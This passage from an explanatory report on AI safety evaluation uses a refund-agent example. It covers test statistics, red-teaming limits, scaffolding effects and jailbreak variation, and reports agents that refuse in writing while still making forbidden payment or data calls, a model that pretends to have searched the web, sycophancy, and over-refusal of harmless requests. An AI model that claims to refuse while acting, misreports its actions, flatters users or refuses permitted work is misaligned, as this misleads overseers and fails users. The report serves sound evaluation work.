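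If the shares are uncertain, the shop can use a range in the calculation. With hostile requests at 40% to 60% of the total, the agent's failure rate would be between 4.6% and 6.4%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a system that combines three models' readings of chemical hazard pages. Replacing a fixed share of 20% for one kind of chemical with a range of 5% to 35% increased the width of the range for the system's failure rate from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty came from the limited testing of the models, so in that case more tests would have helped more than better usage data.

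### What a clean test rules out

The calculations so far treat the failure rates as known, but a test only estimates them. Suppose the shop runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make this result less likely, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this limit when there are no failures.

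The clean test is compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar uses, but also with no failures. Reporting only "no failures found" would leave readers to guess which failure rates the testers had ruled out.

The limit rises if the mix of requests changes. Suppose 270 of the 300 trials were routine and 30 were hostile. Thirty clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of almost 10% on hostile requests, so if half of all requests in use are hostile, the overall limit rises to about 5%. Bishop and Povyakalo show that, to a close approximation, the limit is multiplied by the largest ratio between any request type's share in use and its share in the test, which is five here.

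As a remedy, they suggest running extra tests on the kinds whose shares are uncertain. If another 120 hostile trials were also clean, the shop's limit at the 50/50 mix would return to 1%. In their own example, a tester runs 3,000 clean trials on five kinds of demand, with only six trials on the rarest. The upper limit is 0.1% if the real shares match the test, but 4% if the rarest kind makes up about 10% of demands instead of 0.2%. With 300 extra trials of that kind, the 4% limit would have been about 0.2%.

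#### Trials that are not independent

Running one simulated complaint 300 times would show a lot about how a system handles that complaint but very little about how it would handle the next customer. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore counts repeated runs of a task as one case, and groups cases that share a customer or account. Tunctürk and colleagues had the same problem with their chemical hazard pages. Their 267 usable model calls covered only nine chemicals, so they put the effective number of trials between 9 and 267. When they counted by chemical instead of by call, they could no longer tell whether a majority vote of the three models was better or worse than the best model alone.

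Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, which has a milder form of the same effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the shop's 300 trials would be equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper limit would be nearer 2% than 1%. The correction is approximate, but it can only make a clean result less reassuring.

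Kaur found a published result that readers can't fully interpret because it lacks these details. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model states that four of 328 test prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produce a harmful response (0.3% to 3.1%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

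#### Deciding with an uncertain rate

Zhao illustrates the use of such limits with a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions. A company will accept the assistant only if the upper 95% limit on serious failures, such as wrong billing advice, is below 2.5% of conversations. In the hypothetical test, the estimated rate is 1.8% and the upper limit is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept it. The true rate may well be below 2.5%, but the company needs more evidence to rely on that.

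### What a red-team test can support

A *red team* is a group of testers who try to make a system misbehave. Developers often cite red-team results as evidence that a model is safe to release. Kaur sets out three requirements for drawing that conclusion.

- *Statistical sufficiency:* the test is large enough to distinguish a real difference in safety from chance.
- *Distributional validity:* the test inputs represent the ones the system will meet in use.
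- *Structural generalization:* a good result reflects a lasting property of the system, and not just a learned response to the particular prompts in the test.

For the first requirement, Kaur examined eight widely used test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. The table shows the chance that a test finds no failures at several true failure rates, assuming the trials are independent.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
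|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have enough prompts to keep the chance of missing a failure that happens once in a hundred prompts below 5%. None has enough for a failure that happens once in a thousand, which would take about 3,000 prompts.

Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time, and a test would need about 3,700 prompts per model to detect it 80% of the time. A developer that reports that a new version is safer based on 500 prompts may be right, but the test is weak evidence.

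These figures depend on the assumed failure rates and the number of prompts, and Kaur did not run any of the models. The suites also measure different things. One tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz.

On the second requirement, Kaur compared the wording of the AdvBench and HarmBench suites with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. Prompts within the suites were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real questions. This is a reason not to treat a suite's failure rate as the rate in ordinary use. But the suites are meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. It is still unknown how similar the suites are to real attacks, which is the comparison that matters most for misuse.

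A test with no failures puts no upper limit on failures in deployment unless there is a justified link between the test inputs and the real ones. All the failures could come from a kind of input that is almost absent from the test and very common in deployment. The reweighting formula provides one such link if its assumptions hold.

For the third requirement, Kaur relies on other researchers' attacks, which reword, encode or translate a harmful request until a model that refused the original complies. Kaur recommends that developers report the usual score alongside results on reworded prompts and on kinds of attack that are new to the model.

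#### Skilled testers instead of more prompts

For rare failures, using more capable testers may help more than lengthening a list of prompts. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it does not succeed against a new system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a system would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure to reduce the odds that its failure rate is one in a thousand, rather than half that, by the same factor.

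A team's failure is much less informative if the team also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, because it then fails almost as rarely against acceptable systems as against unsafe ones. The success rate against unsafe systems, which is the figure people tend to quote, is therefore not enough. These percentages are hypothetical, and real ones are difficult to measure. The shop could start by giving its testers an agent with a known weakness and seeing how often they find it. It would also have to count a whole campaign as one trial, because a hundred messages aren't independent trials if the tester learns from each reply.

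### Whether open-ended use has a settled mix

The formula needs the future shares qₖ, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* argues that there may be no justified way to state them for open-ended conversation. Assigning a probability to every possible message doesn't make future messages follow those probabilities. Past conversations don't establish the future shares either, because users respond to what the model writes. The paper concludes that an average score can't serve as a guarantee when nobody can justify the assumptions connecting the test to future conversations.

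This is correct about guarantees, but past conversations may still be good enough for a forecast. OpenAI researchers tested this on ChatGPT, a very open-ended product (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those in real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

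The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For example, the researchers predicted that 25 in every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 would contain hateful content, and the real figure was 39. They had fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

They also measured how much the change in conversations mattered by running GPT-5.4 on users' conversations with GPT-5.2 and then on users' conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. If users' messages depended heavily on which model they were talking to, the two sets of failure rates should have differed greatly. The largest difference was a factor of about 2.5. Most of the large forecast errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. The worst was for a behaviour in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast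 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

Older conversations were also useful, but less so. When the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

So past use was still informative, even over a couple of years and without a settled distribution. But a factor of two to five is a wide margin for anyone who must meet a fixed limit. A simpler forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model, did about as well overall for GPT-5.4. The simulation was better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, where it was more accurate in eight of 11 cases. The study also covered only one product, whose users and uses changed gradually. Williams and colleagues warn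 against applying the results to a sudden change in what a model can do, such as the shop's move from chat to payments.

Very rare failures are also hard to predict, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to extrapolate from smaller tests by studying how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, and how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows. This method also depends on past queries being representative of future ones.

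The objection has less force for the refund agent than for a general chatbot. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency* allows that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution, and the shop can do much to keep its workflow bounded. Each case concerns one order and ends in a payment, a refusal or a transfer to staff. The shop already sends messages in other languages to staff, and it can do the same with any other kind it hasn't tested. It can't keep the share of hostile requests constant or stop hostile customers from learning, so those parts of the mix need regular measurement.

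The shop can then test the forecast against its reviews of settled claims. If half of the requests are hostile, the formula predicts about 11 wrong decisions in a random sample of 200. If staff find 25, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Either the shop has misjudged the mix or the agent now fails more often on at least one kind of request. Sorting the 25 cases by kind would quickly show which.

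## When the software around the model changes

The reweighting formula works only while the agent's failure rate on each kind of request stays the same. A new scaffold can change those rates even if the model and the requests don't change. Researchers measure this by comparing a model's scores on the same questions with and without a scaffold.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, did this with the February 2026 versions of six leading models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The study used four benchmarks:

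- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Some passages don't contain the answer, and the right choice is then "unknown".
- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.
- The sycophancy benchmark has 500 multiple-choice questions in which a user describes their own views and asks for an opinion. The model passes if it doesn't pick the answer the user would like.
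- XSTest and OR-Bench together supply 375 harmless requests, many of which sound dangerous, and 125 harmful ones. The model should answer the first group and refuse the second.

Each model went through the questions in four ways:

- *Direct:* the model gets the question and answers it.
- *ReAct:* the model reasons in up to five rounds and may use a calculator, a scratchpad or a text search of the question.
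- *Critic:* a second copy of the model looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content in the answer, and the first copy may then revise it once.
- *Map-reduce:* the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls (the "workers") answer those, and a final call combines their answers.

Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick an analysis afterwards for its striking result. The study collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro although the study had requested Gemini 3 Pro, so requesting a model by name evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be the one that replies. Because of these exclusions, the study has no sycophancy results for Gemini.

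### Small average effects, large individual ones

Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with a critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The drop of 7.3 percentage points under map-reduce (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1) means about one more unsafe answer in every 14 questions. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as equivalent, and both ReAct and the critic met that standard.

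The results for each benchmark are less reassuring than those averages, which on their own might lead a buyer to conclude that ReAct and the critic are harmless. This table gives the change from direct answers in percentage points, using only questions with a result in both setups.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
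| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic's average effect is close to zero because a large loss on BBQ nearly cancels gains elsewhere. On BBQ, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and raised it from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. Models that had just been warned about bias seem to have become less likely to name anyone, even when the passage contained the answer.

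A follow-up on 300 BBQ questions supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and varied only the reviewing instructions. Mild instructions moved accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Instructions to search hard for bias lowered accuracy in all six, by 2.3 points in Opus and 22 in Mistral. The shop could have the same problem if it added a reviewer told to look for fraud. The reviewer might prevent some wrong payments but also turn away customers who are owed money, so the shop would have to count both.

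The gain on XSTest and OR-Bench under map-reduce also needs careful interpretation, because three-quarters of the requests are harmless and a scaffold that makes models refuse less often will usually raise the score. GPT-5.2 improved, wrongly refusing 37.1% of the harmless requests under map-reduce compared with 57.1% when asked directly. But Llama 4 refused fewer of the harmful requests, 83.2% under map-reduce compared with 94.4% when asked directly.

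The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The 0.5% is an average over models and benchmarks whose scores moved in different directions, so it hides some large effects. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold.

### What map-reduce left out

Map-reduce did so badly largely because the workers never saw the answer options. Suppose a passage mentions two people without saying which was late, and the options are the two names and "not enough information". A worker given only the sub-question "Who was late?" may well answer with a name. The final call sees the full question and its options, but it is working from the worker's confident answer.

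Gringras checked this by recording what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 input questions but in 8 of the 423 worker inputs. In a separate run on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras gave the options back to the workers.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
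| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options therefore account for nearly all of the loss in Opus and apparently none of it in Llama 4. This attribution is approximate, because the new prompt also told workers to consider the options, and that reminder may have helped by itself. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to have caused the loss, because when five models were given the whole question and reasoned step by step, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

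Two scaffolds with the same name can also differ in what they pass on. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has a map-reduce chain that shows workers the original question. On a sample of 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that version and 28 with Gringras's. A record that says only "map-reduce" would omit whether workers see the original question. The shop could also leave out needed context by having one call judge whether a headset in a photograph is broken without including the policy's exclusion of damage by the customer.

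### Opposite changes on the same questions

The sycophancy results are the best argument for testing each model separately. The table shows how often each model resisted giving the answer the user wanted.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
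| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The average barely changed, although Opus's resistance fell by a third and Llama 4's nearly tripled. A buyer who chose Opus because it ranked first in the direct test would have got the third-best model under map-reduce.

One possible reason is that when the models split the questions, some of their sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions and others left them out. Opus repeated such details for half of the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter. When Opus repeated them, it resisted the user's view 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% when it didn't, and Llama 4 showed a similar gap. A worker without information about the user's views can't tailor its answer to them. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions that led models to repeat personal details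 may differ from the rest in other ways.

### Multiple choice and free answers

Map-reduce had turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for the workers, so Gringras tested how much question format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with options and once in their own words. Two of the five question sets were controls with no safety content. One covered facts about AI systems, and the other was MMLU, a general knowledge test.

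| Questions | Multiple choice | Free answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the three safety benchmarks differed by about 5 to 20 points between formats, but the scoring method differed too. Software checked the chosen letter in each multiple-choice answer against a key, while a language model judged the free answers against a written standard. The judge may accept a careful, hedged reply where the key allows only one letter. These figures therefore don't show that models behave more safely when they write freely, because they don't separate the model's effect from that of the measuring procedure. A language model rechecked 30 of the free BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but no person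 rescored them blind.

The format also changed which model came first on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led in multiple choice with 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, and Opus led in free answers with 75.0% to GPT-5.2's 60.0%. Each model had only 70 sycophancy questions, so these figures are rough. Still, a refund agent doesn't answer multiple-choice questions, so the shop should prefer a score from free answers if the developer has one.

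The scoring rule can matter as much as the format. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by looking for key phrases. When Gringras rescored the same answers with a language model as judge, four of five exploratory findings shrank, reversed or disappeared. In one of them, the measured rate at which intermediate steps leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.

### Whether one score can rank models

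Many buyers would like a single safety score for each model. To estimate how reliable such a score would be, Gringras calculated a *generalisability coefficient*, G. It is the share of the variance in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models:

G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(error))

V(models) is how much the models would differ when averaged over every scaffold and benchmark of this sort. V(error) is the extra variance from using only these four scaffolds and four benchmarks. A G of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with a different selection of scaffolds and benchmarks, and a G of 0 means the ranking reflects only the selection.

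The estimate is 0.251. In percentage points, the models' average scores have a standard deviation of about 5, and lasting differences alone would produce only about half of that. Most of the error comes from different models doing well on different benchmarks.

However, the 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.879, because the calculation uses only five models. The composite score could therefore be worthless for ranking or quite good. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on such a score, which seems right, but the study hasn't shown that the score is useless. Expanding the tests to eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the estimated G only to 0.51.

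### How far these results reach

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so a scaffold that loses the answer options looks especially bad. The scaffolds were basic versions without web access or memory, and models under ReAct used a tool in only about a quarter of runs. A configuration error also capped scaffolded answers at half the planned length.

Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software and was also one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 to 5.6 points, so the main result doesn't depend on Opus. The sycophancy questions also came from an older Claude model, which may have helped or hurt Opus in ways that are hard to check.

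The study covers bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals, but none of the more dangerous capabilities, and it looks only at what models write. Its scaffolds could do arithmetic and search text but could not make payments.

### From words to actions

Cartagena and Teixeira, whose agents sometimes refused a request in writing while carrying it out, tested models with imitations of consequential tools from six fields, including finance, medicine and law. For each field, they wrote seven forbidden requests, some with manipulative framing, and two legitimate ones. Software rules flagged every forbidden call regardless of what the model wrote. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs in February 2026. The table shows the share of runs on forbidden requests in which the model made no forbidden call.

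| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to check authorisation | Encouraged to call tools first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude looks much safer than the others under neutral instructions because it called no tool in 74% of those runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% were free of forbidden calls, and Claude no longer stood out. DeepSeek's odd improvement in the last column has a similar explanation, since its share of runs with no tool call rose from 7% to 35%.

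I wouldn't conclude from this that Claude was no safer than the rest. The requests were for forbidden things, so not using the tools was often the right response, and looking only at runs with a tool call leaves out the runs in which the model behaved best. But an agent that never opened the payment system would make no wrong payments and still be useless to the shop, so telling caution from mere avoidance requires checking whether the model also completes legitimate requests.

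For some models, a written refusal was weak evidence that the model hadn't made a forbidden call. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. Even with the reminder to check authorisation, there were 219 such runs across the six models. Some of these may be less serious, because the model may have looked up the data and then withheld it. This doesn't apply to refunds, because the money has gone once the call succeeds.

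The unsafe-call rates Gupta and colleagues found for requests refused in chat came from runs without added pressure. Their 2,304 prompts also include a version of each request with pressure added. Under pressure, Qwen3 14B made an unsafe call on 66% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat, the worst result in the study.

Pressure was the smaller part of the problem, since Qwen's figure was already 52% without it. Under pressure, Mistral 7B went from 29% to 35%, and the other three models stayed the same or improved slightly. Standing instructions with safety reminders helped every model, but by very different amounts. Without added pressure, they cut the share of refusals that failed to carry over from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

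#### Which part of the change matters

Adding tools to a chat model usually means changing several things at once. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated them. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests and added one change after another:

- Instructions to behave like an agent, with no tools available, had little consistent effect. Refusal rates changed by between −2 and +8 points.
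- When the models could see the relevant tools but had instructions to reply in words, refusals fell in all eight, by 6 to 39 points compared with chat.
- When the instructions told the models to act, the total fall reached 16 points in the best case and 84 in the worst.

As in Gringras's format test, the scoring method changed between conditions. A language model judged the replies in conditions without tools, while software checked for the relevant tool call in the others. But the scoring was the same before and after the instruction to act was added, and refusals fell at that step in every model, so the change in scoring can't explain the whole result. The software would also have counted a harmful written answer as a refusal if the model made no tool call, which would make the fall in refusals look smaller than it was.

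Rodríguez and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. After adding the tools, they could still tell from this activity whether a request was harmful, but the signal had to be stronger before the models refused. If that is right, the models kept their capability to recognise harm, but their propensity to act on it changed.

These were fairly small models. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested newer commercial models inside five existing agents for chemistry and biomedical research. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to each model with and without each agent's software, three times per request, and counted a request as a failure if any of the three replies was harmful. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests by itself and on as many as 72% inside one agent, but inside another it did no worse than by itself.

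GPT-6-Luna, the newest model the researchers tested, did no worse on plain requests inside any of the five agents than on its own. But an attacking program that kept revising its request in response to the model's replies succeeded on 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% inside the agents. The researchers ran this attack only once for each combination, and they don't yet know which parts of the agents' software caused the increases. The pattern is still a reason for the shop to test more than polite requests, since a customer who wants money can keep arguing.

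*HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 combinations of model and scaffold and found that the models' safety rankings could change substantially from one scaffold to another. The model that ranked safest in somebody else's agent may therefore not be the safest in a buyer's own.

### When refusals do carry over

The evidence is mixed. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether training a model to refuse in writing also makes it less likely to use a tool for harm. They gave seven small open models a tool that fetches a web page, and asked each model to use a given page for a harmful purpose. Then they trained each model further on 80 written refusals and 80 ordinary replies, none of which contained a tool call.

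In three of the seven models, harmful tool calls fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. So what a model learns about refusing in words can affect how it uses tools. Results for the other four models were inconclusive because two stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced garbled calls, and one called the tool less often for all requests.

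Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, so a repeat might give different results. Their tool could only read pages, and the results may not hold for one that moves money. The findings also do not make the chat refusal rate a good measure of an agent's safety. Before the extra training, 33.6% of the harmful calls came with a written refusal, and some harmful calls remained after the training.

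The study also found the opposite failure. Mistral 7B called the tool for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, but it often gave a harmful answer from memory instead. Across both routes, it produced harmful responses to 67.2% of the requests. A tester who looked only at tool calls would have missed most of these responses.

### Which results survived

Factual knowledge held up best. The models Gringras tested answered 500 questions about how AI systems work, and no scaffold significantly lowered any model's score. Yet under map-reduce, 30.9% of individual answers switched between right and wrong, with the gains and losses almost cancelling out. The shop could reasonably reuse an average like that one, but it couldn't assume that the model would still get a particular question right.

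Bias and truthfulness scores mostly carried over to ReAct, which kept the whole question together, but not to map-reduce. Bias scores also didn't carry over to the critic. Models still refused when the role in their instructions changed, but often stopped refusing when tools were added. Model rankings were among the least reusable results, because a different scaffold or question format could reorder them.

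For the refund agent, the developer's evidence that the model can understand a refund policy is probably still useful, as long as every call that needs the policy includes it. The refusal rate the developer measured isn't usable without a new test.

### A bridging test for the refund agent

A *bridging test* is a small new test that checks whether an old result still holds after a specific change. The shop wants to know whether the model, which refused most dishonest claims in chat, still refuses them when it can pay them. The shop should give the same claims to four setups and compare each setup's results with those of the one before.

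| Setup | What a drop in refusals would suggest |
|---|---|
| The bare model in chat, scored as the developer scored it | The shop has a different model version or a different scoring method |
| The same, with the shop's standing instructions | The instructions weaken refusals |
| The same, with tools visible but only written replies allowed | The presence of tools weakens refusals |
| The finished agent | Permission to act, or the rest of the scaffold, weakens refusals |

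The first comparison is with the developer's published figure. Without it, the shop might blame its tools for a difference that was there from the start. Lee, Sriram and Erichson recommend keeping the bare model as a reference for the same reason.

The shop should score payments and messages separately. A run fails on payments if the agent tries to make one the policy doesn't allow, even if the payment filter stops it. The shop should also count how many wrong payments get through. A run fails on messages if the agent reveals private data or promises money the customer isn't owed.

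About half the claims should come from customers who are owed a refund, so that an agent that avoids its tools can't pass. Some of the dishonest customers should keep arguing after a refusal. The messages should describe what the customer wants without naming the shop's tools, because customers don't know those names and naming them can change the result. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, naming the tools changed the result for GPT-5.2 by 10 percentage points under neutral instructions, but not significantly for the other five models.

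Someone should also log what each call to the model receives, and check that the refund policy and payment limit reach every call that needs them. Reading a sample of full transcripts is also worthwhile. In a side test of agent toolkits, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two of them. Much of it came from a scoring program that wrongly counted the word "I" as a chosen answer, an error nobody would have found by looking at the scores. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points.

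#### How many claims to test

The shop can start by giving the agent 30 dishonest claims that the model refused in chat. In Gupta and colleagues' study, even the best model made unsafe calls on about 10% of the requests it had refused. At that rate, 30 independent claims would produce at least one wrong payment about 96% of the time. A single wrong payment might be chance, since a model may also comply when a refused request is repeated in chat, so the shop should repeat the chat requests too. If the agent makes several wrong payments and the model still refuses the claims in chat, the shop can discard the chat figure and measure the agent from scratch.

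A clean result on 30 claims rules out only large failures. Suppose the shop wants to show that refusals have fallen by no more than 5 percentage points. For matched claims, if the true rate hasn't changed, the number needed for an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence is roughly:

n ≈ 6.2 × (share of claims whose outcome changes) / (allowed fall)²

In Gringras's study, about 15% of answers changed between safe and unsafe when the same question went through a scaffold. At that rate, the shop needs to test about 370 claims for a 5-point limit and about 2,300 for a 2-point limit.

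Running the claims may cost less than preparing them. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in model fees for their whole experiment. The shop's agent would probably cost more per run because it takes more steps, but most of the work is in writing the claims, imitating the payment system and deciding what counts as a wrong payment. The shop needs to run the claims again whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the tools or the order of the agent's steps, but it can reuse all of that work each time.

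If the agent fails, the first thing to try is clearer standing instructions. A reminder to check authorisation improved all six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested, though by very different amounts. The shop should keep its payment limit and its filter whether or not this works. When the researchers used software to block forbidden calls, the models still attempted them about as often as before, but less private data reached their replies.

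## When the model itself is changed

A bridging test isolates the effect of new software only if the underlying model is the one the developer tested. A product name is weak evidence of that, since Gringras requested Gemini 3 Pro and often got answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The shop may also change the model on purpose, for example by training it on past refund cases. The developer's results then describe a model the shop no longer uses.

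### One name, several versions

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a model's name can refer to. A *checkpoint* is one exact set of weights, a *variant* is a named release such as the instruction-following or reasoning version, and a *family* is a group of related variants. A test result belongs to one checkpoint, but many catalogues don't clearly separate the three. Li and colleagues, who work for a business that compares hosting companies, report that 23 companies in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. Hosts of the same model could differ in speed, how much text they let the model take in, and how they handled errors.

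Some hosts also round the weights to fewer digits, which makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's service for comparing chatbots, warns that hosts may not clearly disclose this.

The same weights can give different results when a different program runs them. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on six text-generation programs, keeping the weights, hardware and settings the same. For 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst programs were less than 6 points apart. But one small reasoning model scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on school mathematics, depending on the program. That model also showed an 8.9-point variation in the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around refusals. Tiny rounding differences can change one word of an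 answer and then everything after it, and some of the programs also have different default settings. A record therefore needs to name the program and its version as well as the checkpoint.

Some online services may not run the named model at all. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the published weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026). In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight products from each of three unofficial resellers of well-known models, comparing the replies with those of a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale.

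Four of those 11 matched a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a reseller would have little financial reason to supply, so some of these matches may be wrong. However, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of honest services in a controlled trial. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that scores within 2 points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of hard science questions, so a buyer who checked only that score would not have noticed the difference.

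Safety tests run through the resellers understated harmfulness in some cases and overstated it in others. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google but only about 0.67 through the resellers. Under another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. Three resellers are too few to show how common substitution is, but results from such a service could be recorded under the wrong model.

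#### Checking which model is answering

If the shop downloads the weights, it can compare the file's checksum (a short code computed from its contents) with one the developer has published. With an online service, it can check the model's *fingerprint*. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has a different pattern of answers when asked for a random number or a coin flip. A tester asks a few such questions many times and compares the pattern with the known model's. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) needs five questions and 250 requests in total, as well as a trusted fingerprint stored beforehand, which a developer could include in the model's record.

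A mismatch doesn't prove that the host has swapped the model. As *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, honest hosts choose their own temperature, standing instructions and software, usually without documenting them. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a host's standing instructions can make text-based tests falsely indicate a substitution, so its method instead compares which tools the model calls. A match applies only to the time of the test, since the host could switch models the next day or send some requests to a cheaper one.

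### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, usually on examples of a particular job. The shop could fine-tune an open model on thousands of old complaints and its best clerks' replies. The result would be a *derivative model*, meaning any model made by training, merging, compressing or distilling an existing one. (*Distilling* means training one model to imitate another.) The new model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the old one, even though nothing in the clerks' replies is harmful.

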